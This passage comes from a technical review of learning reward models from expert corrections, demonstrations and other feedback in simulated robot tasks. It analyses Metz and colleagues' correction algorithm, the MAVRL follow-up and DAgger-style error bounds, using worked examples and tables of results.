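4. Add up the expert's rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t.
5. Once all four experts have run, pick the candidate with the highest return, r*.
6. Compute the return of the learner's segment, r_orig, with the same discounting.
7. If r* is greater than r_orig, add the expert's segment to the demonstrations, and add the learner's and expert's segments as a pair to the corrections. Otherwise, add nothing to either list.

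Suppose the walker catches a toe at step 300 and its episode ends at step 345, so the learner's segment has only 45 steps. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the discount factor of 0.99, which Metz and colleagues used for the walker. Each run earns a constant reward while it lasts and nothing afterwards.

| Run from the state at step 300 | Steps upright | Points per step | Discounted return |
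|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 45 | 1.1 | 40.0 |
| Expert A recovers slowly | 50 | 1.5 | 59.2 |
| Expert B falls | 30 | 1.3 | 33.8 |
| Expert C lunges forward and is about to fall | 50 | 2.0 | 79.0 |
| Expert D regains a steady walk | 50 | 1.8 | 71.1 |

Expert C wins, and 79.0 is more than 40.0, so C's 50 steps become a demonstration. Those steps and the learner's 45 steps together become a correction. The program throws away the other three runs.

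Expert D's run is clearly the better advice, but the algorithm selects C's because it counts only the first 50 steps. Suppose a steady walk is worth 200 points from there on, and C falls immediately. Discounting the 200 points by 0.99^50 leaves 121, which brings D's total to 192, compared with 79 for C. If the algorithm counted these later points, it would add D's recovery to the data instead of C's lunge.

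Metz and colleagues did explore a score that includes the value of the final state, though for ratings and comparisons instead of corrections. They call it the optimality gap:

$$\Delta=V_e(s_{\text{start}})-G-\gamma^{L}\,V_e(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here G is the segment's discounted return, L is its length in steps, and V_e(s) is the expert's estimate of its own return from state s. In the MuJoCo tasks, V_e was often nearly the same at the start and end of a segment, so the gap ranked segments much as their rewards did, and the main experiments use the rewards. The paper notes an exception for states that show catastrophic failure, which matters a lot for corrections because many of the most useful ones begin or end close to a fall.

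The discount factor also changes what the algorithm selects for. Metz and colleagues used 0.8 in the driving tasks, so the first ten steps account for 89% of the weight. An expert can win on those ten steps, drive poorly for the other 40, and still have all 50 added to the dataset. In Swimmer, where the factor is 0.9999, all steps count almost equally.

Segments that end early cause another problem. The learner's segment stops when it falls, but the algorithm as printed has no such check for the expert, which always takes 50 steps. A walker earns one point for each step it stays upright, so an expert can outscore the learner just by falling later. Suppose the restart is at step 340 and the learner falls after five more steps, for a discounted total of 4.9 points. An expert that falls after seven steps earns 6.8 and counts as a correction, even though it also fell. If the best expert falls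 after four steps, it earns 3.9 and the segment is dropped.

The simulator version also matters because, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, earlier versions gave the reward for being healthy on every step, even to a robot that had fallen. Metz and colleagues used version 5, which gives it only to a healthy robot. If the actual code also lacks the check, an expert could still collect some reward by sliding forward on the ground, and the data would then include states that no normal episode contains. These problems do not arise in HalfCheetah and Swimmer because their episodes do not end on a fall.

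### How far the expert's states lie from the learner's

Let ν(s₀) be the share of kept segments that begin in state s₀, and let e be the expert that won from there. With L = 50, the distribution of states in the expert's segments is

$$\mu_E(s)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\sum_{s_0}\nu(s_0)\,P_e(s_j=s\mid s_0)$$

At j = 0 this is just ν, so all of those states also occur in the collected episodes. They make up one state in 50, or 2%, which is the only overlap the procedure guarantees. The expert usually picks a different action in these states, so the guaranteed overlap in state-action pairs is zero.

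From j = 1 onward, the expert's actions determine the state, and the state distribution drifts from the learner's towards the expert's. How fast it drifts must vary a lot. A late checkpoint in mid-stride already acts roughly as the expert would, so the expert's states may stay close to the learner's for all 50 steps, but after a stumble they may diverge within a few steps.

Recorded data from similar tasks give some idea of where the drift leads. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) compares state-action pairs from expert and medium-quality policies in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The expert pairs form dense clumps and are less spread out than the medium-quality pairs. The paper also uses k-means to group nearby pairs around shared centres. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the expert data return to the same groups more often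 than the medium-quality data.

If Metz and colleagues' experts behave like this, the ends of their segments will resemble one another much more than the beginnings do. A dataset of 10,000 corrections would then contain many different transitions into a normal gait and many near-duplicates of the gait itself. But 50 steps may be too short for the ends to become very similar, and each of the four experts has its own gait.

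Using four experts broadens the coverage but can harm behavioural cloning. Suppose that from nearly the same posture, one expert recovers by swinging the left leg forward and another by bending the right knee. Cloning with a squared loss pulls the policy towards the average of the two sets of torques, which may not produce a recovery. The mixture is less of a problem for a reward model, which can give both recoveries a high score.

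### Demonstrations that begin in the learner's states

Metz and colleagues formally define a demonstration as a draw from the expert that does not depend on any particular segment. In practice, however, step 7 of the algorithm adds the same expert segment to both lists, so demonstrations begin in the same learner states as corrections and go through the same filter.

The two types of feedback therefore have identical expert states, so any difference in their results must come from the segments the expert's are compared with in the reward model's training data, rather than from the expert's coverage. A correction is ranked above the learner's attempt from the same state. Metz and colleagues rank demonstrations above behaviour from random policies, because this worked better than using other suboptimal behaviour. If a simulated robot stumbles, a correction pairs the stumble with the recovery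 from it. A demonstration pairs the recovery with random movement, which differs from it in so many ways that the comparison provides little information about the stumble.

Demonstrations that follow the definition look quite different. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, runs a near-optimal policy to produce demonstrations and does not model corrections. One illustration uses a ten-by-ten grid and a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. After two demonstrations, the model's uncertainty about the reward is low along the expert's path, but the reward remains undetermined in large parts of the grid. Training on 256 comparisons gives the model information about a wider area.

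That contrast is partly due to how Baur and colleagues collected the data. In the grids, the segments for comparisons came from a policy that moves at random, which covers more squares than an expert heading for the goal. The contrast therefore doesn't show that demonstrations always have narrow coverage. The demonstrations in the 2025 experiments begin in up to 10,000 different learner states, so they should include many situations that an expert starting normally never reaches.

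### Segments that drop out

The filter in step 7 changes the distribution of starting states. If ν₀(s₀) is the share of all learner segments that begin in s₀, and p(s₀) is the probability that the best of the four experts beats the learner from there, then

$$\nu(s_0)=\frac{\nu_0(s_0)\,p(s_0)}{\sum_{s'}\nu_0(s')\,p(s')}$$

States from which the experts cannot improve on the learner become rarer, or vanish if p is zero. This table shows the effect on 10,000 segments, again with invented numbers:

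| Start of the segment | Segments before | Share before | Kept | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or clumsy walking | 5,000 | 50% | 98% | 56.3% |
| Stumble the expert can correct | 1,500 | 15% | 90% | 15.5% |
| Fall that no expert can stop | 500 | 5% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Fast, steady walking by a late checkpoint | 3,000 | 30% | 80% | 27.6% |

The filter removes only 13% of the segments, but it reduces the frequency of unstoppable falls by a factor of almost nine. The overall discard rate alone would not show this reduction.

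Losing these falls matters less for a reward model than for cloning. If a correction starts at step 300 and succeeds, the learner's fall up to step 345 is still in the dataset as the losing segment, so the reward model can learn that those states are bad. It has no example of how to recover in the last moments before the fall, but recovery may be impossible by then. A cloned policy is trained only on the expert's segments, so it learns nothing about these states and cannot distinguish those that no expert can rescue from those that nobody tested.

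The filter is weak when the learner is already good. Suppose a late checkpoint is exactly as good as the four experts, and each of the five runs is equally likely to have the highest return. An expert then wins in four cases out of five, which gives the 80% in the table. Many corrections of good behaviour would therefore improve the return only slightly, and by luck. In the fifth case, where the learner beats every expert, the algorithm discards an example that might have been worth copying.

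Metz and colleagues do not report how many segments they discarded. They say the demonstrations contain 500,000 state-action pairs for cloning, which is what 10,000 segments of 50 steps would give if the filter removed none. They may have drawn extra learner segments to replace the discarded ones, or the figure may be rounded. Replacement would restore the dataset's size but not its distribution, because the new segments would have to pass the same filter.

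An older method, AggreVaTe, from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), keeps this information. The learner acts until a random moment, the program tries one action, and the expert then takes over until the end of the task. The program records the state, the action and the total cost that followed. If the expert fails from a given start, the program records a high cost instead of an empty entry. Since the expert continues to the end, a lunge like C's would also be scored properly. However, the runs are longer. A walker episode can last up to 1,000 steps, so a run to the end could take 20 times as long as a 50-step segment.

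Metz and colleagues could get most of this benefit by storing every start with all five returns. The filter could still select segments for training, and anyone could check afterwards where it had removed others.

### What the appendix compares

In appendix B.2, Metz and colleagues raise almost exactly the question of coverage by asking how the generated demonstrations and corrections are distributed, how they compare with the existing episodes, and how the choice of expert affects them. They answer with plots of returns and pictures of the robots.

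The plots compare the return of each learner segment with the return of the expert segment used as feedback. Both vary widely, which Metz and colleagues attribute to bad starting states, from which even a successful recovery may yield a low return. This variation is indirect evidence that the corrections cover some bad states, because experts that always started from good states would have much more uniform returns. The plots don't show which bad states are covered or how many.

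The plots are weaker evidence that the experts meaningfully improve on the learner. If the plots show only segments that passed the filter, the expert's return is higher in every case by construction. Only the size of the improvement is then informative, and it is overstated because the failures are missing.

The pictures show selected moments from a learner segment and the matching expert segment in HalfCheetah and Ant. Metz and colleagues conclude that experts make better use of good starts and can often recover from failures. The examples clearly illustrate what a correction is, but a few selected segments cannot establish how often recoveries happen among 10,000.

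Neither comparison measures a state-action distribution. Returns cannot measure one, because very different behaviour can earn the same return. For example, a walker might earn 60 points by recovering slowly and staying up, or by rushing forward and then falling. Metz and colleagues' project page presents the feedback types and training results but no measure of coverage. The effect of the choice of expert is also unresolved, although the algorithm produces the data needed to study it by running all four experts from every start. With 10,000 starts, it generates 2 million expert steps per dataset and discards at least 1.5 million of them.

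The missing measurement would take little extra work, because Metz and colleagues already sort the collected state-action pairs into about 10,000 clusters per task for a different type of feedback. To see how much of the collected behaviour has expert behaviour nearby, one could assign every expert pair to its nearest cluster and count the clusters that receive at least one. To see how much of the feedback is new, one could count the expert pairs that lie further from their cluster's centre than, say, 99% of the collected pairs do. Doing this for each of the 50 steps would show how fast the expert drifts away from the learner. Running the same count on states alone would separate new situations from new actions in old situations.

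*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes counting the distinct state-action pairs in a dataset and dividing by the count in a reference dataset of the same size. This ratio would not be enough here, because it does not show whether the two datasets overlap.

*Learning from Failure* (2026), a study of real robots, comes closer to what is needed. For each of three tasks, it plots states from successful runs, states from failed runs, and the states a model predicts after a correction. In the examples discussed, the predicted states lie near successful ones. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and tends to preserve neighbours but not distances, so they can suggest overlap but not measure it. Metz and colleagues also have t-SNE plots of their collected pairs and could add the expert's pairs to them.

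*Learning from Failure* also reports a more practical test, in which the robot carries out one short correction from each of 30 failed states and the original policy then resumes until the episode ends. The same test would suit the walker and would immediately expose lunges like C's. If the learner can keep walking after the expert's 50 steps, the correction has led back to states that the learner can handle. If it falls again, the useful feedback stopped too early.

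### Imperfect experts and borrowed learners

Metz and colleagues regard the experts themselves as the biggest limitation. Their ratings and comparisons come straight from the true reward, while corrections and demonstrations can only be as good as the expert that produced them. The experts' average returns over ten evaluation episodes show how much this differs between tasks:

| Task | Best expert | Fourth-best expert | Fourth as a share of best |
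|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,550 | 5,095 | 92% |
| Walker2D | 5,860 | 3,717 | 63% |
| Swimmer | 359 | 317 | 88% |
| Ant | 4,306 | 3,990 | 93% |
| Hopper | 3,557 | 3,206 | 90% |
| Humanoid | 6,255 | 5,683 | 91% |

The walker's weakest expert may walk slowly or fall often, and its average return doesn't show which. In either case, the best expert probably wins most of the comparisons, so the walker's corrections may mostly show a single gait. The winners are likely to be more mixed in the other tasks. However, these returns come from ordinary episodes, and the expert that is fastest from a normal start may not be the best at recovering from a stumble. Counting how often each expert wins would show whether one expert dominates the corrections.

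The learner in these experiments is also unusual because its behaviour comes from the experts' training. Metz and colleagues chose this so that all types of feedback would concern roughly the same trajectories and be easier to compare. It also helps coverage, because the late checkpoints already behave much like the experts, so the collected episodes and the feedback overlap more than they would with an unrelated learner. The policies they later train on the feedback use the same settings as the experts, so these policies probably make similar mistakes during training. A learner with a different training method might fall in ways that none of the 20 checkpoints did, and the corrections would then start from the wrong states.

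The procedure also requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. Without one, Metz and colleagues suggest asking the expert for a single better action in each recorded state. As in DAgger, the feedback then adds no new states, though it can cover hopeless ones. The filter also cannot remove bad advice, because there is no expert return to compare with the learner's.

To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues add noise to the feedback, and its effect on coverage depends on the type of feedback. For corrections, noise only changes which of the two segments counts as better, mostly where their returns are close, and leaves the states and actions the same. For demonstrations, they add random numbers to the recorded states and actions without running the simulator again. They estimate that a noise level of 1 is roughly equivalent to ordinary Gaussian noise of a quarter of a standard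 deviation. Each state-action pair for the walker contains 23 numbers, so the combined shift per pair is about 1.2 standard deviations.

Such a shift makes the demonstrations look more varied, so a distance-based measure could overstate their coverage. But the noise changes from step to step, so the altered walker jumps between postures 125 times a second, and its next state no longer follows from its last action. Some of the postures may be physically impossible. When a person demonstrates badly, by contrast, a small mistake leads to a real, slightly worse posture, which calls for a different next action and may lead to further mistakes. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their version is simplistic. A closer imitation would add the noise to the expert's actions while the expert runs from the saved state, so that the simulator computes the result of each mistake.

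## Reward models trained on expert-generated feedback

Metz and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each type of feedback and then trained policies on its predicted rewards. Each reward model is a six-layer neural network that averages the outputs of four overlapping sub-networks. The reward models stay fixed while the policies train, so they get no new labels if a policy reaches states that the feedback did not cover.

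The study compared corrections and demonstrations with four other types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between two learner segments, descriptions (the average true reward in a cluster of similar state-action pairs), and preferences between two such clusters. The labels for all four come directly from the true reward.

### The losing half of each pair

Corrections and demonstrations use the same winning expert segments, but the losing segment is the learner's own attempt in a correction and random behaviour in a demonstration. Both segments in a correction start from the same state, so the label can depend only on what happens next. The true reward would predict every label correctly, because the procedure keeps a pair only if the expert's return is higher, and so would resemblance to the expert. The two rules give different results for a policy that does well with a gait none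 of the experts uses. Resemblance predicts labels less reliably in ordinary comparisons, because a segment from one checkpoint can win one pair and lose the next.

Corrections also never pair two expert segments. Suppose the expert recovers from a stumble in one segment and earns 59 points over 50 steps, while in another it starts in full stride and earns 237. Both segments are preferred in their own pairs, but no pair shows that the second earns four times as much. The reward model has to infer this from how preferred segments differ from rejected ones.

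Metz and colleagues drop comparison pairs whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns. Their algorithm for corrections has no such margin, so the data still include corrections that only narrowly outperform good late checkpoints.

Demonstrations have the opposite problem, because the two segments are so different. Formally, the paper requires a demonstration to score at least as high as every possible trajectory, but the training pairs enforce this only against random ones. A short calculation shows what reward such pairs favour. Let p_E(x) be the probability that the expert produces segment x, and p_R(x) the probability that a random policy does. For an unlabelled pair x and y, drawn independently from the two sources, the probability that x is the expert's is

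$$\frac{p_E(x)\,p_R(y)}{p_E(x)\,p_R(y)+p_E(y)\,p_R(x)}$$

This equals the Bradley-Terry formula if the predicted total reward of x is log(p_E(x)/p_R(x)) plus a constant. The probabilities of the environment's transitions are the same for both policies and cancel, which leaves

$$\hat R(x)=\log\frac{\rho_E(s_0)}{\rho_R(s_0)}+\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_R(a_t\mid s_t)}+c$$

where ρ_E and ρ_R are the distributions of starting states. If the random policy picks all actions equally often, each step earns the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action. Apart from the term for the start, this is behavioural cloning in the form of a reward, and the true reward does not appear in it at all.

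In practice the network won't get close to this ideal, because expert and random segments are too easy to tell apart. Once the expert segment's total reward is 5 points higher, or 0.1 per step, the loss is already down to 0.007, and further training does little to refine the reward. A slow shuffle, for example, is neither expert nor random, so demonstrations hardly determine whether it should score near the top or near the bottom. Corrections do include slow shuffles, as the less preferred segments.

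### Returns and correlations

In three tasks, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the experts. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, the policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and cluster preferences generally did best, though demonstrations beat every other type in Swimmer.

The success of descriptions is consistent with an effect of coverage, since the 10,000 clusters span all the collected state-action pairs and each has its own label. But the experiment also changes how much information each label contains. A description gives the numerical value of the true reward for a single step, which is much more information than knowing which of two 50-step segments is better.

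Metz and colleagues also measured the correlation between each model's predictions and the true reward on separate validation data. In the MuJoCo tasks, the correlation was high for most feedback types but lower for corrections and demonstrations, which they attribute to the dependence on expert policies. Higher correlation did not reliably lead to better policies. In Ant, the predictions correlated well with the true reward, but the policies were poor. In Humanoid, demonstrations produced near-expert policies despite a low correlation.

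The length of the segments could explain much of the Humanoid result. A humanoid moving at random usually falls within a few dozen steps. If its segment ends there, as the learner's segments do, a demonstration might pair 50 expert steps with 20 random ones. A constant reward of 0.2 per step would then give totals of 10 and 4, and a loss of only 0.0025. This reward is uncorrelated with the true reward, but training a policy on it would favor staying upright for as long as possible. The simulator gives 5 points for each step the humanoid is upright, so standing for 1,000 steps would earn about 5,000 points, or 80% of the best expert's 6,255.

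The appendix fits this explanation. The humanoid policies trained on the raw predictions, but for the walker and Swimmer, Metz and colleagues subtracted a running mean, which removes any constant reward. Retraining the humanoid's reward model on segments of equal length would test this explanation directly. If the policies then got much worse, the original reward model had mostly learned to favor long episodes.

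The explanation must be different for Swimmer, which cannot fall and has segments of equal length. Random wriggling hardly moves it forward, whereas the experts make coordinated waves. A reward for expert-like actions gives credit for every part of the wave, even parts that produce little speed at that moment. This may make it easier to learn from than a reward for speed alone. This explanation is only a guess, and demonstrations were just the best of several weak results in Swimmer.

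As Metz and colleagues expected, the trained policies mostly did not surpass the experts, because the data contain no better behaviour. Demonstrations and corrections pose a further problem. A walker that runs one and a half times as fast as any expert earns more true reward but looks less like the expert, so a model that has learned to reward resemblance would give it a lower score. Comparisons, however, include examples in which faster segments are preferred to slower ones, and a network might extend that pattern to speeds beyond the experts'.

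Metz and colleagues also trained policies by cloning the demonstrations. Cloning and the demonstration reward use the same expert states and actions, so a difference between their results can't come from the coverage of the expert's data. It could come from the random segments, from the practice a policy gets in the simulator when it trains on a reward, or from the size of the networks, since the cloned policy has two layers of 32 units and the reward models have 256 units per layer. They plotted the cloning returns as a baseline and did not run the variants that would separate these causes.

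One experiment varied the amount of data by drawing smaller samples from the full datasets. Performance fell for all types of feedback, but relatively little for comparisons. A smaller sample from the same source is more likely to miss rare situations, but its overall distribution stays the same, so the experiment tests the amount of feedback more than which situations the feedback covers.

### Noise and combinations

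The correlation with the true reward generally fell as noise increased. It fell most for ratings and comparisons, while descriptions were more stable. Demonstrations started from a lower correlation but changed less, probably because a slightly scrambled expert segment still looks nothing like the random behaviour it is paired with.

The policies were often surprisingly robust even when the reward models were much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise acts like label smoothing, a technique that keeps a model from becoming too confident in its training labels. Noise mostly flips pairs with similar returns, so the model would rely more on the pairs that clearly differ. The near-ties among the corrections make this plausible. A simple check would be to apply the 10% margin to corrections and see whether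 noise still helps. With only three runs per noise level, some of the improvement could also be due to chance.

Corrections did worst in early trials on HalfCheetah, which used a simpler procedure with feedback on single steps instead of segments. The trials averaged the normalised predictions of several reward models. Every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Leaving corrections out of combinations of three also raised returns considerably.

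These trials are weak evidence against corrections in general. A good action often lowers reward at first and raises it later, as when a walker slows down to regain its balance. A 50-step segment can include the later gain that a single step leaves out. HalfCheetah's episodes also never end in a fall, so the trials did not include the situations in which a correction should help most.

In the main experiments, the combination of all six types matched the best single type in HalfCheetah but did no better than average in Walker2D. One version gave more weight to models that were more certain about a state-action pair:

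$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}$$

Here μ_i is the prediction of model i and σ_i is the standard deviation across its sub-networks. This should work well for feedback with uneven coverage, because each model would count mainly where it has data. But it depends on σ_i being large where data are missing, and the paper notes that the uncertainty estimates may be badly calibrated. Four sub-networks trained on the same data can easily extrapolate to similar wrong values, which would make σ_i small.

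### What could explain the low correlations

The paper's own explanation is expert bias. For corrections, this bias can affect which pairs exist but not whether their labels are correct, since without noise every retained correction agrees with the true discounted return. The experts' habits appear only in the preferred half of a pair, and starts that the experts cannot improve on are left out.

Limited coverage could also lower the correlation, since demonstrations contain little mediocre behaviour and the validation data probably contain a lot of it. But the bound on value error depends on errors in the states that the trained policy visits. A reward model can therefore predict rewards inaccurately for clumsy walking and still produce a good policy. It can also fit all the validation data and fail in a posture that only the new policy reaches. Measuring the correlation again on episodes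 from each trained policy would show whether either happened in Humanoid and Ant.

*Shaping* changes the reward but leaves the best policy the same. One kind adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state. Suppose a gait alternates between state A, worth 1 point, and state B, worth 3. With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 4 and no discounting (γ = 1), the shaped rewards are 5 and −1. Each cycle still earns 4 points, but the correlation with the original rewards is −1. A low correlation therefore might not mean that the reward is wrong. Metz and colleagues used ordinary correlations, which cannot distinguish shaping from real errors.

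The contrast set is the only factor their design even partly isolates, because corrections and demonstrations share the same winners. But replacing the learner's segments with random ones changes both the states in the data and the size of the gap between winner and loser. One could separate these effects by keeping all the correction segments, shuffling the partners, and labeling the new pairs with the true return. The states and actions would stay the same, so any change in the results would have to come from the pairing and the labels.

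### One reward for several kinds of feedback

MAVRL, the follow-up by Baur and colleagues, fits a single reward function to all the feedback at once and keeps track of how uncertain it is. The approach is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a broad guess about the reward and narrows it as evidence comes in. One round of training works like this:

1. Draw a small batch of each type of feedback.
2. For every state and action in the batch, a network outputs a mean reward and a variance. The initial guess is a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
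3. Draw a possible reward for each state and action from this distribution.
4. A second network estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s.
5. Compute how probable the observed feedback would be if these rewards and values were correct.
6. Adjust both networks to make the feedback more probable. Penalties keep the rewards near the initial guess and make them consistent with the values, so that the reward of a step is close to Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action.

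Step 5 uses a different formula for each type of feedback. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ratings depend on which of several thresholds a segment's return passes. A stop, in which a supervisor ends a run, becomes more likely as the learner's mistakes accumulate. For a demonstration, the probability of each expert action is

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,b))}$$

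where Q* is the value of an action if the best policy takes over afterwards, and a higher β means a more reliable expert. The contrast here is with the other actions available in the same state, not with a random episode. In a grid with five possible actions, β = 10, a best action worth 1.0 and four others worth 0.8, the expert would choose the best one 65% of the time. The formula is therefore sensitive to fairly small differences in value, but it applies only in states on the demonstrated path.

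Inferring a single reward also avoids a problem with averaging separate models, where a model with no evidence about a square still changes the estimate of its reward. Suppose a model trained on comparisons estimates the reward of one square at 0.8 with a variance of 0.1. The demonstrations never visit that square, so a model trained only on them still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A plain average gives 0.4, and weighting by certainty as in the formula above gives 0.61. Joint inference leaves the estimate at 0.8, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about that square. When Baur and colleagues averaged separately trained models, the policies scored 54.9 on a grid with cliffs and 47.3 on one with traps, compared with 100.0 and 95.3 for MAVRL. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is a nearly optimal policy trained on the true reward.

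### One demonstrated route

In the ten-by-ten grids, comparisons informed the model about squares far from the expert's path, whose rewards the demonstrations left undetermined. This was partly because the comparisons came from random movement and partly because they provided much more data. Each of the 256 comparisons had two ten-step segments, for a total of 5,120 steps, or about 51 per square. There were only two demonstrations, and an expert can cross the grid from corner to corner in 18 moves.

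The comparisons had wide coverage, but reward models trained on them sometimes gave high rewards to bad squares that the segments often passed through. Models trained on ratings reliably identified the goal but left the rewards around it unclear, while models trained on stops mainly identified squares to avoid.

For the main results, each grid had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Baur and colleagues trained a policy on each learned reward and averaged its return over ten runs:

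| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliffs | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

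For the grids, they also report the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. This distance is unaffected by shaping, positive scaling and constant shifts, which makes it a better measure than plain correlation for the question left open above. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent, and unrelated rewards score about 0.71.

| Grid | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
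|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffs | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| Sparse reward | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.470 | 0.413 | 0.383 |
| Traps | 0.627 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.719 | 0.520 |

In the grid with cliffs, the demonstration gave the worst reward function of any single feedback type but a much better policy than comparisons or ratings. Shaping can't explain this, because the distance ignores shaping, but coverage can. The grid's moves are deterministic, so a policy that follows the demonstrated route never leaves it, and reward errors elsewhere do no harm unless they lead the policy off the route. Adding stops to the demonstration raised the return from 80.4 to 99.2, perhaps by lowering the reward of squares that had led the policy off the route.

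In the grid with traps, the reward learned from a single demonstration was about as far from the true reward as an unrelated one would be, and the policy scored only 46.5. An expert avoids traps, so its path contains no trap squares. The comparisons used episodes from a randomly moving policy, which presumably fell into some traps, and they were the best single type of feedback in this grid.

These numbers are also a reason for some caution about the Humanoid result. A reward can be wrong over most of the state space and still produce a good policy, but the same kind of feedback fails when learning a good policy requires information about states the expert avoids.

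Baur and colleagues then made the learned rewards harder to use by adding random moves to two of the grids. They kept the reward functions fixed and retrained the policies. If one move in ten is random, an agent has about a 21% chance of completing a 15-move route without deviating. Cloned policies and those trained on several single-type rewards got worse quickly, whereas policies trained on the reward from all four types held up better. This is what one would expect if the single types had left the rewards for squares around the route undetermined.

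In a version of LunarLander with stronger gravity and added wind, cloning failed badly, but rewards learned from demonstrations remained useful. The policies using those rewards could train in the wind, whereas the cloned policy stayed fixed, so the comparison reflects the benefit of retraining as well as the quality of the reward.

The LunarLander score of 115.7 looks like an exception to the rule that learners do not surpass their experts, but it could also mean that the reference policy was not very good. For this task, Baur and colleagues tuned the policy-training settings together with those of the reward model, which may have helped policies trained on learned rewards beat the reference.

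### How much of the gain is extra feedback

The combined reward in each grid rests on 385 pieces of feedback, far more than any single type had. With a fixed total of 64, the advantage mostly disappears:

| Grid, 64 pieces of feedback | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffs | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 61.9 |
| Sparse reward | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 52.9 |
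| Traps | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |

Comparisons alone beat the full combination in two grids and roughly tied with it in the third. Combining two types worked better, and the best pairs in the three grids scored 99.1, 88.2 and 75.5. In LunarLander, where the total was 256, the full combination reached 112.4, just below demonstrations alone. Baur and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that combining types "reliably beat using any single type alone", which is too strong given these results and the LunarLander row in the main table.

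The scores for demonstrations are also hard to reconcile. In the grid with cliffs, a single demonstration scored 80.4 in the main experiment, but the equal-budget version, which allowed more than one, scored 45.4. The standard errors in the equal-budget grids are often around 10 points, and the training settings came from a separate search. Differences of 10 or 20 points in the grids are therefore weak evidence that one feedback type is better than another.

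### When the demonstration is bad

In a final set of tests, Baur and colleagues corrupted one type of feedback while the model continued to assume that it was reliable. The table gives the scores of the combined reward in the three grids:

| Corrupted type | Cliffs | Sparse reward | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
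| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

Corrupting the demonstration did by far the most damage, even though the demonstration was one of 385 items. In two of the grids, it was about as harmful as corrupting everything.

The comparisons were corrupted at least as badly, to the point of being nearly random. But errors in 64 random comparisons largely cancel out, whereas a bad demonstration is consistently misleading. In these tests the expert's β was 0.1, while the model assumed 10. With the action values in the earlier example, such an expert picks the best action 20% of the time, no more often than chance, while a β of 10 implies 65%. The formula also treats each step as separate evidence, so a random walk of 30 steps counts as 30 nearly optimal choices, and the reward has to rise wherever the walk went.

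MAVRL does not model corrections, so these results don't show how a joint reward would handle them. Baur and colleagues note that adding another type of feedback requires only a probability formula for it. The simplest choice for a correction would be a Bradley-Terry comparison between the expert's segment and the learner's. One could also apply the demonstration formula to each of the expert's actions, which would provide evidence along thousands of short recovery paths instead of one long route. An unreliable expert's mistakes might then partly cancel out, as they did for the comparisons, unless the expert makes the same mistake every time it recovers.

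## Expert labels on the learner's own states in DAgger

An expert's labels can also train a policy directly, without a reward model. How much label coverage matters then depends on how one wrong action affects the rest of the episode.

### How cloning errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the cost of a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the episode length. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. On the states the expert visits, the cloned policy's action differs from the expert's with probability ε_t at step t, and ε is the average of these probabilities.

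Until its first mistake, the learner is on the expert's path, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, it may be in states that the data do not contain. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon$$

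For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. No policy can have a total cost above 100 over 100 steps, so the bound is vacuous, as it is whenever ε is at least 1/T. For a walker episode of 1,000 steps, the bound is informative only if the error rate is below 0.1%.

The worst case is possible, though. An average error of 1% could mean that the policy is always wrong at step 1 and always right at the other 99 steps. If the first mistake is irreversible, the cost is 100. Evenly spread mistakes do less damage, but the growth is still close to quadratic in short episodes:

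| Steps | Bound T²ε | Even 1% error, no recovery | Even 1% error, each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
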